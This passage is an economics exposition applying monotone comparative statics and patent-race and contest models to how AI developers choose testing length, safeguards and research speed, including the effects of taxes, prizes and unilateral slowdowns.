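The gain from the long test falls from 30 for the first system to 15 for the second, so the payoff doesn't have increasing differences. It does have single crossing, because the long test is better for both systems. The long test multiplies the payoff by 1.6 for the first system and by 4 for the second, so the logarithm of the payoff has increasing differences, which also implies single crossing.

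When a developer makes several choices at once, the ordinal counterpart of supermodularity is quasisupermodularity. It requires that if moving from the meet x ∧ x′ up to x does not lower the payoff, then moving from x′ up to the join x ∨ x′ does not lower it either, and that if the first move raises the payoff, so does the second. The condition always holds when there is only one choice variable.

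Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, proved that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for the set of best plans to rise with t on every sublattice of plans, and to rise when the set of available plans moves up in the strong set order. The payoff must be quasisupermodular in the plan, and it must have single crossing in the plan and t.

A developer's choice of test length is guaranteed to rise with t for every possible menu of lengths only if single crossing holds. Suppose it fails, so that a developer prefers a six-month test to a two-month test at a low t, but the two-month test at a higher t. If a regulator allows only those two lengths, testing falls as t rises.

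Ordinal reasoning can also produce a sure sign where the original payoff seems to have none. Suppose a developer releases N products and gives each q hours of testing. Each product is worth v(q), and the total cost of testing is C(Nq), so the payoff is N·v(q) − C(Nq). A higher N raises both the benefit and the cost of an extra hour per product. Dividing by N leaves the best q unchanged and gives

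v(q) − C(Nq)/N.

N now appears only in the cost term. The marginal cost of q is C′(Nq), which rises with N if each additional hour of testing costs more than the last. In that case, a developer with more products tests each one less, whatever the shape of v. If marginal cost instead falls as total testing grows, the developer tests each one more. Sarver uses the same step to find how a monopolist's sales per customer change with the number of customers.

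### Adding a cost can reverse the sign

The long test in the table was free. If it costs 20 more than the short one, the gain from it is 10 for the less dangerous system and −5 for the more dangerous one. The developer then gives the more dangerous system the shorter test, because even a long test would probably not lead to a successful release.

The main weakness of single crossing is that a sum of two payoffs can lack it even when each part has it. The revenue in the table has single crossing, and so does a cost that is the same for both systems, but revenue minus cost does not. Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, found the precise conditions under which sums keep it. Those conditions matter most for developers who are unsure about their rivals, because their expected payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs against each possible rival.

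Increasing differences are preserved under addition. Sarver proves that f(x,t) − px has single crossing for every price p if and only if f has increasing differences, so no weaker condition on f guarantees single crossing at every price. If increasing differences fail somewhere, the gain per month of testing is larger at t than at t′, and any price between the two gains reverses the choice. If the long test in the table is two months longer than the short one, the gain per month is 15 for one system and 7.5 for the other. A price of 10 per month gives the reversal above, as does any other price between 7.5 and 15.

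A modeller who leaves out the cost of testing can prove that greater danger always lengthens tests, but a small addition to the model can undo that result. Similarly, if t is a rival's action and single crossing holds only before costs are included, the developer's best reply could rise or fall as t increases.

### A more patient developer tests at least as long

Even single crossing is a stronger condition than some problems need. A developer that can release at any moment chooses from an unbroken range of dates, not between two dates far apart. *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2009) introduced a weaker condition for choices from such a range and applied it to deciding when to stop an activity.

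The payoff is f before a change and g after it. Single crossing requires that, for every pair of dates x′ < x″, if x″ is at least as good as x′ under f, it is also at least as good under g, and likewise for strict preference. Interval dominance requires this only for pairs in which x″ is at least as good under f as every date from x′ to x″. Quah and Strulovici prove that if interval dominance holds, the best choices from every interval are higher under g than under f. They also prove the converse for payoffs that have a maximum on every interval.

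To apply this to testing, let u(t) be the value of testing for one more moment at time t, after subtracting what the delay costs. (Here t is time, and the changing condition is the discount rate δ, the rate at which the developer marks down future gains and losses.) A test of length x is worth

V(x) = ∫₀ˣ e^(−δt) u(t) dt.

The function u may change sign many times. V has a local peak wherever u turns from positive to negative. The discount rate doesn't move these peaks and affects only which one is highest, so a calculation that follows one peak as δ changes will show no effect.

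For example, suppose u is 10 per month in the first month, when testers find serious flaws quickly. In the second month, u is −11 because the testers are rebuilding their tools while sales are delayed. In the third month, the testers benefit from the new tools, and u is 12.

| Months of testing | Value at a discount rate of 5% a month | Value at 12% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 9.42 |
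| 2 | −0.45 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 10.14 | 9.12 |

The more patient developer tests for three months and the less patient one for one month. The choice switches between three months and one at about 8.7 percent, where the gain from the third month just offsets the loss from the second.

The values at zero and two months break single crossing. If those were the only dates allowed, the patient developer would release at once and the impatient one would test for two months. If they can choose any date, this doesn't matter, because neither would pick zero or two months.

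Quah and Strulovici prove the general result with a test on derivatives. One payoff interval-dominates another if its derivative is at least as large as the other's multiplied by a positive factor that never falls as x rises. For two discount rates δ₁ > δ₂, the derivatives satisfy

V₂′(x) = e^((δ₁−δ₂)x) V₁′(x),

and the factor rises with x. Suppose the impatient developer finds it best to continue from x′ to x″. Then from every moment in between, the flow that remains until x″ must have a non-negative total, or stopping at that moment would have been better. Patience raises the weight on later flows relative to earlier ones. That amounts to adding extra copies of these remaining flows, none of which is negative, so the patient developer wants to continue too. Patience therefore never shortens the best test, whatever the shape of u. It also never lowers the value of having the option to test.

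In practice, u may itself depend on patience, since much of what testing buys is fewer accidents after release. Suppose that after a test of length x, accidents cost L(x) per month for ever. A released system earns ρ per month before accidents, and a month of testing costs c. Working out the gain from waiting one more moment gives

u(x) = −L′(x)/δ − (ρ − L(x)) − c.

If testing reduces accidents, L′ is negative, so a lower discount rate raises u. The derivative test requires only an inequality, which a higher u satisfies, so the result holds.

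Developers also don't know in advance what they will learn from testing. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici 2013) extends the theorem to random flows of value and to a random payoff received on stopping, provided that payoff is never negative. It also shows that if two impatient decision-makers have the same payoffs, a perfectly patient one with those payoffs always prefers the stopping rule of the more patient of the two. A public that shared a developer's payoffs but didn't discount the future would thus gain from any increase in the developer's patience, even one that left the developer somewhat impatient.

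The 2013 paper describes three situations in which the direction can reverse. In one, the choice of dates is limited, as in the example where the only options are zero and two months. This could happen if a company releases only at an annual event or a regulator opens a release window twice a year. In another, the payoff on stopping is negative. If release brings a bill that grows with delay, a patient developer may want to release now and pay it, while an impatient one puts it off.

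In the third situation, the developer controls the pace of the work. In Quah and Strulovici's example, an activity passes through stages, and going at double speed through the opening stage turns a small gain there into a small loss. The middle stages bring a large reward. An impatient agent goes slowly to collect the small gain, while a patient one hurries to the reward and so finishes earlier. Likewise, a patient lab that puts more staff on testing could finish before an impatient one, so calendar months would be a poor measure of how thoroughly each had tested.

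### When a rival may release first

A race adds the danger that a rival releases during the test. Quah and Strulovici model a firm that can improve its product by waiting but doesn't know when its rival will launch. If the firm launches at time t, no later than the rival's date s, it earns φ(t), which rises with t. If the rival launches first, the firm earns w(s), which is less than φ(s). The payoff rises until s and then drops, so it has no derivative at s, where it is highest.

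Suppose a firm gets 6 if it launches first after one month of testing, 10 after two and 12 after three, and gets 2 if it launches second. It counts as first if both firms launch in the same month. The rival launches in month 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The firm's expected payoffs from launching in months 1, 2 and 3 are then 6, 5.2 and 3, so it tests for one month. If the probabilities change to 20, 30 and 50 percent, the expected payoffs become 6, 8.4 and 7, and the firm tests for two months.

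Whenever the ratio of the new probability to the old one rises with the rival's launch date, as it does here, the firm launches no earlier than before. A believable promise by a rival to test longer therefore lengthens the firm's own test or leaves it unchanged.

Single crossing would have required w to rise with s, meaning that coming second hurts the firm less when the rival launches later. That is doubtful for AI systems, because a rival that launches later may have built a better product. Interval dominance doesn't need this assumption. But the model assumes that the value of being first depends only on the firm's own testing. It leaves out any extra profit from a long lead, so one would have to check the sign again if a later rival launch made an early release more profitable.

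### A private developer and a social planner

Policy debates often compare two situations, such as what a company does and what would be best for society. Topkis's theorem covers this comparison when test length is the only choice. Let the planner's payoff be the developer's payoff plus the benefit to outsiders. If longer testing never harms outsiders, the planner gains at least as much from a longer test as the developer does, so the planner tests at least as long. This holds whatever the shape of the developer's own payoff.

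When the developer chooses several safeguards, Milgrom and Shannon's theorem also requires the payoff to be quasisupermodular, and adding the benefit to outsiders can make this condition fail. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that a weaker condition is enough to compare two situations. Some quasisupermodular payoff must lie between the two, meaning that single crossing holds from the lower payoff to the middle one and from the middle one to the higher. Neither of the payoffs being compared has to be quasisupermodular, but if one is, it can serve as the middle payoff.

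Let x be testing and y monitoring, each between 0 and 5. Suppose the developer's payoff is

2x + 2y − x² − y² + xy,

so the two safeguards reinforce each other for the developer. Outsiders gain 10x + 10y − 2xy, because for them the safeguards partly overlap. The planner's payoff is the sum,

12x + 12y − x² − y² − xy,

which is not quasisupermodular. Raising testing from 4 to 5 is worth 3 − y to the planner, a gain when there is little monitoring and a loss when there is a lot. But the developer's payoff is supermodular and can serve as the middle one, and outsiders never lose from more of either safeguard. So the planner must choose at least as much of both. The developer picks 2 of each and the planner 4 of each.

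The same reasoning can be used to rank policies. Amir and Rietzke study a polluting monopolist that chooses its output and its research spending. If emissions depend on output alone, both choices are at least as high under a research subsidy as under an emissions tax, with the choices under no policy in between. Of the three payoffs, only the middle one, profit without any policy, has to be quasisupermodular. One could compare a levy on risky deployment with a subsidy for safety research in the same way, provided the developer's two activities reinforce each other when there is no policy.

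The conclusion covers the two situations and the one in the middle, but it doesn't imply that safeguards rise steadily as a government moves from one policy to the other, so a halfway measure needs its own comparison.

### Weaker ways to rank choices

The strong set order can be too demanding for some uses. In the weak set order, the set of best choices rises if every old best choice has a new one at least as high, and every new best choice has an old one at least as low. A move from {1, 3} to {2, 5} months is a rise in the weak set order but not in the strong one.

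*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) uses this order without requiring the options to form a lattice. Its main example is choice among lotteries. Suppose a developer can test a system, monitor it, do both or do neither. One lottery gives an even chance of both safeguards or neither. Another gives an even chance of testing alone or monitoring alone. One lottery ranks below another if its expected payoff is no higher under every payoff function that never falls when a safeguard is added. An even chance of testing alone or nothing ranks below both lotteries, and so does an even chance of monitoring alone or nothing. Neither of these ranks above the other, and no other lottery below both originals ranks above either of them. The original two therefore have no greatest lower bound, or meet, so the lotteries do not form a lattice.

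Che and colleagues require only that any two options have at least one lower bound with no other lower bound above it, and at least one upper bound with no other upper bound below it. They recover the main results on individual choice using generalised forms of single crossing and quasisupermodularity. In a March 2026 version of the paper, they apply the method to games in which players choose at random among their actions, where earlier theory could not use lattices.

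## A speed race in which effort costs money until someone wins

We can use the same conditions to determine when a developer tests for longer and when it speeds up because its rivals do. Economists worked this out for patent races, in which firms compete to be first to a discovery. Two classic models differ only in when a firm pays for its research. Firms speed up in response to faster rivals in one model, but identical firms slow down in the other.

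### Paying for speed while the race lasts

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, study firms that pay for research only until someone wins. A developer chooses a speed x and pays x per unit of time. Its speed gives it a hazard rate h(x) of making the discovery, and its rivals' hazard rates add up to a. The winner gets a prize V, the losers get nothing, and r is the interest rate. While the race lasts, the developer gains Vh(x) − x per unit of time on average. The expected length of the race, after discounting, is 1/(r + h(x) + a). The payoff is the product of the two:

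U(x,a) = (Vh(x) − x) / (r + h(x) + a).

Past research doesn't affect the hazard rate, so no firm can ever pull ahead, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. A later section covers races in which a firm can.

To see how the best speed depends on rivals, take the logarithm of the payoff:

ln U = ln(Vh(x) − x) − ln(r + h(x) + a).

The rivals' hazard a appears only in the second term. Moving to a higher speed x′ multiplies the denominator of the payoff by (r + h(x′) + a)/(r + h(x) + a), and this ratio shrinks towards 1 as a grows. The logarithm of the payoff therefore has increasing differences in x and a, so the payoff has single crossing, and the best speed never falls when rivals speed up. The argument requires only that h rises with x, so h can have jumps or a stretch where doubling the effort more than doubles the hazard.

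The logarithm is defined only for positive payoffs, but this restriction is harmless because whether Vh(x) − x is positive doesn't depend on a, and a developer would rather stay at zero speed than choose a speed that loses money.

Suppose two developers race for a prize worth $10 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. Going slowly costs $0.2 billion a year and gives a hazard rate of 0.1 per year. Going fast costs $1.8 billion a year and gives a hazard rate of 0.3.

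| Payoff in billions of dollars | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| Go fast | 2.40 | 1.71 |

Each developer does best to match the other. The reason is that a discovery replaces the value of still being in the race, U, with the prize V. When h is smooth and each extra unit of effort adds less than the last, Castañeda Sabido (1994), in *R&D Investment in Strategic Settings*, derives the condition for the best speed, which without an entry fee is

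h′(x)(V − U) = 1.

A faster rival lowers U, the developer's value from racing on. That widens the gap between U and the value of winning now, so the developer is willing to pay more for a quick win.

Lee and Wilde also include a fee for entering the race, which doesn't affect how developers already in the race reply to each other. If the fee in the example were $2 billion, a developer would enter against a slow rival, where it could earn $2.67 billion, but stay out against a fast one, where it could earn only $1.71 billion.

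### What losing is worth

An AI developer may do worse than lose its investment if a rival wins. A company could lose its market, and a state could fear for its security. Let L be the loss a developer suffers when a rival makes the discovery. The payoff becomes

U = (Vh(x) − x − aL) / (r + h(x) + a).

At the best speed, a small rise in a changes the marginal gain from speed by

h′(x)(U + L) / (r + h(x) + a)².

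The slope of the reply therefore has the same sign as h′(x)(U + L). A developer that stops gets −aL/(r + a), which is better than −L because the loss comes later. Its best payoff, U, is at least that good, so U + L is positive and speeds are still complements, even for a developer that expects to lose money overall.

This also holds without derivatives. Adding the constant L to the payoff leaves the best speed unchanged and gives

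((V + L)h(x) − x + rL) / (r + h(x) + a).

The rivals' hazard no longer appears in the numerator, so the logarithm argument still works. A larger L also makes each developer faster for any given a. In the example, once L exceeds $2 billion, going fast is the best reply even to a slow rival.

The sign can change if losing is profitable. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, gives the loser a positive payoff, since competitors can often imitate an invention despite its patent. He finds that replies slope upwards when this payoff is less than the value of continuing the race and downwards when it is more. In the second case the race becomes a waiting game, because each firm would rather let the other pay for the discovery.

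In his numerical example, the prize is 0.23 and the interest rate is 5 percent. When the winner takes everything, each firm's effort is 0.167, almost twice the 0.085 that would maximise their joint profit. When the loser can imitate immediately and at no cost, so that both get 0.23, each firm's effort drops to 0.073, below the joint optimum of 0.129. If the firms instead split a total of 0.23, with about 0.158 for the winner and 0.073 for the loser, each chooses the joint optimum of 0.085. The loser's payoff then equals the value of continuing the race, so each firm's best effort does not depend on its rival's.

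An agreement among AI developers to share the winner's gains would thus slow the race. But if it gave the losers a large share, it could turn speeds into substitutes, so that when one developer slowed down, the others would be encouraged to speed up. The joint optimum in Doraszelski's model is the best outcome for the firms alone and doesn't account for any danger to the public.

In *Strategic R&D Policy*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) use an extension of Lee and Wilde's model for firms or countries, and explain the outcome by a "profit incentive" and a "competitive threat". As Doraszelski describes them, the profit incentive is a developer's effort when its rival does nothing, and the competitive threat is its effort when the rival is certain to win at any moment. The developer's reply slopes upwards if the competitive threat is larger. So one can ask a developer's managers whether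 they would spend more with a rival on the verge of success than with no rival, which is easier to answer than a question about slopes.

### Paying for speed at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had studied the same race with one difference: each firm pays x once, at the start. The payoff is then

Vh(x) / (r + h(x) + a) − x,

and the marginal gain from speed, before its cost, is

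Vh′(x)(r + a) / (r + h(x) + a)².

This rises with a only when h(x) is greater than r + a, which requires a developer to be more likely to make the discovery than all its rivals together. Two or more identical developers never meet that condition, because h(x) is then at most a. Near a symmetric equilibrium, each developer therefore slows down when the others speed up.

In the two-speed example, the timing of costs reverses the reply. Suppose that under Loury's rule, going fast costs $2.5 billion more upfront than going slowly.

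| What a developer adds by going fast instead of slowly, in billions of dollars | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | 2.67 | 2.29 |
| Expected cost if payments stop when someone wins | 2.93 | 2.17 |
| Expected cost if the developer pays at the start | 2.50 | 2.50 |

A fast rival makes speed less rewarding under both rules, because the rival is more likely to win. But when payments stop at the end of the race, a fast rival also shortens how long the developer has to pay. The expected cost of speed falls by 0.76 and the expected prize from speed falls by only 0.38, so going fast becomes worthwhile. When the developer pays at the start, the cost stays at 2.50, and going fast is worthwhile only against a slow rival. If the developer pays half of each bill, the changes in cost and prize cancel, so the gain from speed doesn't depend on how fast the rival goes.

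Castañeda Sabido recommends Loury's version when research consists mainly of fixed costs, such as building laboratories and buying sophisticated equipment. AI developers have both fixed and running costs. A cost counts as fixed here if the developer would still bear it after a rival won. If a rival won tomorrow, a developer could stop paying for electricity and for chips it rents by the month, but it could recover the cost of a data centre only by selling it or using it for something else. A five-year contract for computing power is also a fixed cost, even if the bills arrive monthly.

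As developers move from renting chips to owning them, their speeds may therefore change from complements to substitutes, even if the prize, the technology and the number of competitors stay the same.

The evidence on which model fits other industries is indirect. If firms in an industry are alike and compete for the same innovation, Loury's model predicts more research per firm in concentrated industries, while Lee and Wilde's predicts less. Castañeda Sabido cites 1967 work by Scherer that found more research where concentration was higher, as Loury's model predicts. But a successful innovation can make an industry concentrated, so the correlation is weak evidence about how firms respond to each other.

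### The slowest and the fastest equilibrium

When every developer's best reply rises with its rivals' speeds, we can say a good deal about equilibria without solving for them. Roberts and Milgrom (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, include arms races and R&D competition among the games covered by the theory of strategic complementarities. The theory applies to supermodular games and also to games, like Lee and Wilde's race, that have only the ordinal single-crossing property.

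A lowest and a highest equilibrium always exist, a result that Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, trace to Topkis's work of 1979. When payoffs are continuous, we can find the highest by starting every developer at its maximum speed and repeatedly moving each to its best reply, taking the highest if there are several. No developer can exceed its maximum, so in the first round each speed falls or stays the same. Because best replies rise with rivals' speeds, the same holds in every later round, and the speeds settle at an equilibrium. No equilibrium has speeds above the starting point, and since best replies rise with rivals' speeds, none has speeds above those reached in any later round. The process therefore ends at the highest equilibrium. Starting from zero and taking the lowest replies gives the lowest one.

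Suppose a change raises at least one developer's marginal return to speed and lowers nobody's. At each step of the upward process from zero, speeds are at least as high as they were without the change, so the lowest equilibrium can't fall. The same comparison shows that the highest can't fall either. If developers start at any old equilibrium, their replies raise their speeds or leave them unchanged.

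Developers needn't reply in this orderly way. Vives and Vravosinos report that a large class of adaptive behaviour leads into the range between the lowest and highest equilibria. When the two coincide, adjustment leads to the only equilibrium from any starting point.

In Lee and Wilde's race, each developer loses when a rival goes faster, so the slowest equilibrium is best for all of them. In the two-speed example, each gets $2.67 billion when both go slowly and $1.71 billion when both go fast. Both outcomes are equilibria, so when both developers are going fast, neither can gain by slowing down alone.

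If Loury's race has two developers, A and B, and speeds are substitutes for both, we can reverse B's scale so that a higher action by B means a lower speed. The game then has strategic complements. A subsidy for A alone raises A's speed and lowers B's in both extremal equilibria. A subsidy for both developers has no sure sign by this method, because it pushes A's action up and B's action down on the reversed scale. The reversal doesn't work with three identical developers, because at least two would have the same scale and their speeds would still be substitutes.

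### An equilibrium that moves the wrong way

The theorem covers only the two extremal equilibria, and others can move in the opposite direction. Suppose two developers choose speeds from 0 to 10, and both have the same best reply, which changes in a straight line between the points shown here:

| Rival's speed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

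This reply is S-shaped, rising gently at first, steeply between 4 and 6, and gently again after that. The steep part might come from a threshold in technology, such as the size of computer needed for the next generation of models. The equilibria are at 2, 5 and 8, where the reply equals the rival's speed.

A tax that lowers every best reply by 0.5 moves them as follows, and a larger prize that raises every best reply by 0.5 moves them the opposite way.

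| | Slow equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Fast equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Tax | 1 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Larger prize | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |

The tax raises speed at the middle equilibrium. A modeller who solved only for that equilibrium would report that taxing speed makes developers faster.

But developers would not follow it there. If both are at 5 when the tax comes in, each replies with 4.5, then 3.5, then 2.25, and they approach 1. In 2002, Federico Echenique turned this observation into a general argument, which Vives and Vravosinos summarise. Suppose a policy lowers replies, but an equilibrium moves up continuously as the policy gets stronger. Developers who start at the old equilibrium can only adjust downward, away from the new one. If the policy change is tiny, the two equilibria are almost the same point. Developers who start very near the new equilibrium therefore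 move away from it, so it is unstable. Echenique also proves a partial converse in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (2004), showing that under additional regularity conditions, equilibria that move in the expected direction are stable.

The middle equilibrium is still useful because it marks a tipping point. When both developers start at the same speed, they end at 8 if that speed is above 5 and at 2 if it is below. The tax's seemingly perverse effect of raising the tipping point to 5.5 makes the policy more effective, because more starting speeds then lead to the slow equilibrium.

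The same thing happens in the two-speed race. It has an equilibrium in which both developers go slowly, one in which both go fast, and a third in which each goes fast with 70 percent probability, which leaves the other indifferent between the two speeds. A 2 percent tax on spending raises that probability to 82 percent. Vives and Vravosinos cite Echenique and Edlin's result that mixed equilibria like this third one are unstable under many kinds of learning when rivals' actions are strict complements, as they are here.

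Lee and Wilde's model can have several equilibria, but it doesn't always. Doraszelski proves that it has exactly one symmetric equilibrium when the cost of effort is a power function of the hazard rate, such as its square. The two-speed example has two because developers can't choose a speed in between.

### A slowdown, a tax and a larger prize

If developer A binds itself to a lower speed in Lee and Wilde's race, its rivals face a lower total hazard. The speeds in their slowest and fastest equilibria then fall or stay the same, and adjustment from the old equilibrium can't make any rival faster. If each developer's speed adds to the risk of disaster, A's slowdown is therefore sure to reduce that risk. This holds for every increasing h and any number of rivals, as long as losing is worse than continuing and developers pay for speed only while the race lasts. In Loury's race with identical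 developers, rivals respond to A's restraint by speeding up.

In the two-speed race, a slowdown by A can last even if A doesn't commit to it permanently. If both developers are going fast and A commits to going slowly, B's best reply is to go slowly too. Once B has slowed down, A has no reason to speed up again.

A tax on speed works through a simple equivalence. If a developer pays a tax rate τ on its research spending, its payoff is

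(Vh(x) − (1 + τ)x) / (r + h(x) + a).

Dividing the taxed payoff by 1 + τ doesn't change the best speed, and it gives the original payoff with a prize of V/(1 + τ). A 25 percent tax therefore slows a developer exactly as much as losing a fifth of the prize would. A larger prize raises the gain from speed for any increasing h, so the tax lowers that gain. The tax also divides any loss L from a rival's victory by 1 + τ, which reduces speed too.

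In this model, a tax in one country slows developers in other countries too, or leaves their speed unchanged. It lowers the best replies of the developers that pay it, and their rivals then have less reason to hurry. A government that expects foreign developers to make up for the slowdown must therefore believe that some condition of the model fails, for instance because those developers have already paid for their data centres.

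The size of these effects depends on how close the race is to losing one of its equilibria. In the two-speed example, when the prize is between $9.5 billion and $11 billion, there is one equilibrium in which both developers go slowly and another in which both go fast. Below this range only the slow equilibrium exists, and above it only the fast one. At a prize of $10 billion, a 4 percent tax might change nothing, while a 6 percent tax would make both developers slow down.

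Such a change can also outlast its cause. If a 6 percent tax moves both developers to the slow equilibrium, they will stay there after the government repeals it. Similarly, if enthusiastic investors temporarily push the prize from 10 to 12, both developers speed up and keep going fast after the prize returns to 10.

### Which equilibria developers can reach

When there are several equilibria, the outcome depends on where the developers start and the order in which they revise their choices. Suppose A slows down in the two-speed race while B is still going fast. If B revises first, both end up slow. If A revises first, it goes fast again. If both always revise at the same moment, they swap speeds forever.

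*On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary 2026) shows how to find the slowest and fastest equilibria that developers can reach from any given starting point by a sequence of individual best replies. The method finds the slowest by first letting developers only slow down, one at a time, until nobody wants to slow down further, and then letting them only speed up in the same way. Reversing the two steps gives the fastest.

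As developers revise their speeds, in whatever order, the range between these two equilibria can only shrink. This is true even if developers move at the same time and never settle. Neary proves these results for games with two actions per player and states that they extend to more actions if each best reply is unique.

His example has six players, who can stand for developers that go slowly or fast. Each watches certain others and prefers to go fast when more than 60 percent of them do. The pairs that watch each other are 1 and 6, 6 and 2, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 4 and 5. There are four equilibria: all slow, all fast, only 2, 3, 4 and 5 fast, and only 1, 2, 3 and 6 fast.

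Suppose that developers 1 and 3 start slow and the others start fast. Three developers then want to change speed. Developers 1 and 3 want to speed up, and developer 6 wants to slow down. The outcomes that remain possible depend on which of the three changes first.

| First change | Slowest reachable equilibrium | Fastest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 speeds up | All fast | All fast |
| 3 speeds up | 2, 3, 4 and 5 fast | All fast |
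| 6 slows down | All slow | 2, 3, 4 and 5 fast |

A regulator that could restrain one developer would do most by keeping developer 1 slow until developer 6 has slowed down. After that, no sequence of replies leads to everyone going fast. Restraining developer 3 as well would keep it from speeding up before developer 2 has slowed down, and developer 2's slowing down leads to the all-slow equilibrium.

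The equilibrium with 1, 2, 3 and 6 fast lies between all slow and all fast, but developers can't reach it from this start. Developer 4 would have to slow down, and it does that only after developer 2 has slowed down. Developer 2 slows down only while 3 is still slow. Once 2 and 4 are slow, 3 has no reason to speed up, and 2 has no reason to speed up again while 3 and 4 are both slow.

Neary's method also shows that a unilateral slowdown has to last until rivals respond. If A slows down alone from a fast equilibrium, its best reply is to return to its old speed as long as its rivals haven't changed theirs, which would restore the old equilibrium. In the S-shaped example, A would have to hold its speed at 4 until B had replied by dropping from 8 to 3. A could then choose freely, and its best reply would be 2.5. If A's promise to stay at 4 expired before B replied, A would go back to 8.

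## A leader and a laggard compete for one prize

In Loury's race, a developer speeds up in response to a rival speeding up only if it is more likely to win than all its rivals together. With one leader and one laggard, only the leader meets that condition, so the two respond to each other in opposite ways.

Economists usually study this case as a contest, in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get the effort back if they lose. In the standard version, developer i chooses effort xᵢ, wins a prize V with probability xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂), and pays cᵢ per unit of effort. Its payoff is

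Uᵢ = V·xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂) − cᵢxᵢ.

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) restates an earlier justification for the ratio, in which each unit of effort produces one independent attempt and the best attempt wins. If all attempts are equally likely to be the best, a developer that makes three of the four attempts wins 75 percent of the time.

### A reply that rises and then falls

At developer i's best effort, one more unit adds as much to its expected prize as it costs. With j as the rival, this gives

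V·xⱼ/(x₁ + x₂)² = cᵢ, and therefore xᵢ = √(V·xⱼ/cᵢ) − xⱼ.

The slope of this reply is

dxᵢ/dxⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)/(2xⱼ).

The slope of i's reply is positive while i puts in more effort than its rival, zero when the two are equal, and negative when i puts in less. As the rival's effort grows, the reply therefore rises to a peak of V/(4cᵢ), then falls to zero when the rival's effort reaches V/cᵢ. A developer far ahead of a weak rival can relax, but it works harder when the rival comes closer. When a developer is already behind, more effort by the rival makes the developer's own effort less likely to change the result, so it cuts back.

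Suppose the prize is 100, and a unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2. In equilibrium, the leader's effort is 22.2 and the laggard's is 11.1, so the leader wins two-thirds of the time. The leader's reply has a slope of +0.5, so if the laggard cuts its effort by 1, the leader cuts its own by about 0.5. The laggard's reply has a slope of −0.25, so if the leader cuts its effort by 1, the laggard adds about 0.25.

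The opposite signs don't depend on the ratio. When exactly one of the two developers must win, their chances add up to 1, so the laggard's effort affects the leader's marginal chance of winning in the opposite direction from the way the leader's effort affects the laggard's. With a fixed prize, speeds therefore can't be complements for both developers, or substitutes for both.

The laggard's response also changes direction if the leader cuts its effort enough. As the leader's effort falls from 22.2 to 12.5, the laggard's rises from 11.1 to 12.5. If the leader cuts further, the laggard's effort falls too, and it is back at 11.1 by the time the leader has cut three quarters of its effort. In this example, the laggard never adds more than 1.4 units.

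### Who gains by moving first

In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) asked how much effort a player would choose if it could commit before its rival chose. He found that the favourite, meaning the player with a better than even chance of winning, commits to more effort than it would if both chose simultaneously, while the underdog commits to less. Each does so to get its rival to exert less effort.

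| | Both move at once | Leader moves first | Laggard moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 22.2 | 50 | 18.75 |
| Laggard's effort | 11.1 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Total effort | 33.3 | 50 | 25 |
| Leader's payoff | 44.4 | 50 | 56.25 |
| Laggard's payoff | 11.1 | 0 | 12.5 |

If the leader moves first in the example, it more than doubles its effort and the laggard gives up. If the laggard moves first, it cuts its effort by almost half, and the leader also reduces its effort. In an experiment reported in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), favourites who moved first did overcommit, and total spending rose.

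The leader would rather move second, because it earns 56.25 that way and only 50 by moving first. Baik and Shogren's comment *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1992, reprinted 2008) added a stage in which each player chooses whether to move early or late. The laggard does better by moving early whatever the leader does, and the leader then prefers to wait. Wolfgang Leininger reached the same result independently in 1993. He also proved that total spending is lower in this order than when both move at once, as *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) recounts.

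A leader and a laggard in a contest agree on who should move first, unlike the developers in the earlier complements game, who may each wait for the other. If the leader and laggard can choose their timing freely, we should expect the laggard to offer restraint first.

The laggard's offer works only if the leader can see it at no cost. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, show that even a tiny cost of observing the first move eliminates the advantage of making it. If the laggard were sure to choose 6.25, the leader could predict this and would not pay to check. But if the leader doesn't check, the laggard does better by choosing 11.9 against the leader's 18.75. The only equilibrium is the original one, with efforts of 22.2 and 11.1.

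The first mover's advantage survives a small cost of observation if the second mover observes results instead of effort, because luck affects results and observing them therefore reveals something new. So a laggard that wants the leader to respond to its restraint should pay to publish the evidence itself, or let the leader see how the laggard's systems perform.

The case for early restraint weakens with more than two developers. Dixit found that a player overcommits if no rival has a better than even chance of winning. Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proves that commitment doesn't help when there are two identical players and their chances of winning take the ratio form with diminishing returns to effort, but that it does help when there are more than two players. According to *Sequential rent seeking* (2000), firms that move one after another earn less in total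 than they would by moving simultaneously.

### Contests without the ratio

Dixit's proof covers the ratio form of contest, including versions where effort has diminishing effects, and a form in which the chance of winning depends on a difference between the two players' efforts. Kirkegaard extends it to a much larger family of contests, in which each developer's performance is random, more effort makes good performances more likely, and the better performance wins.

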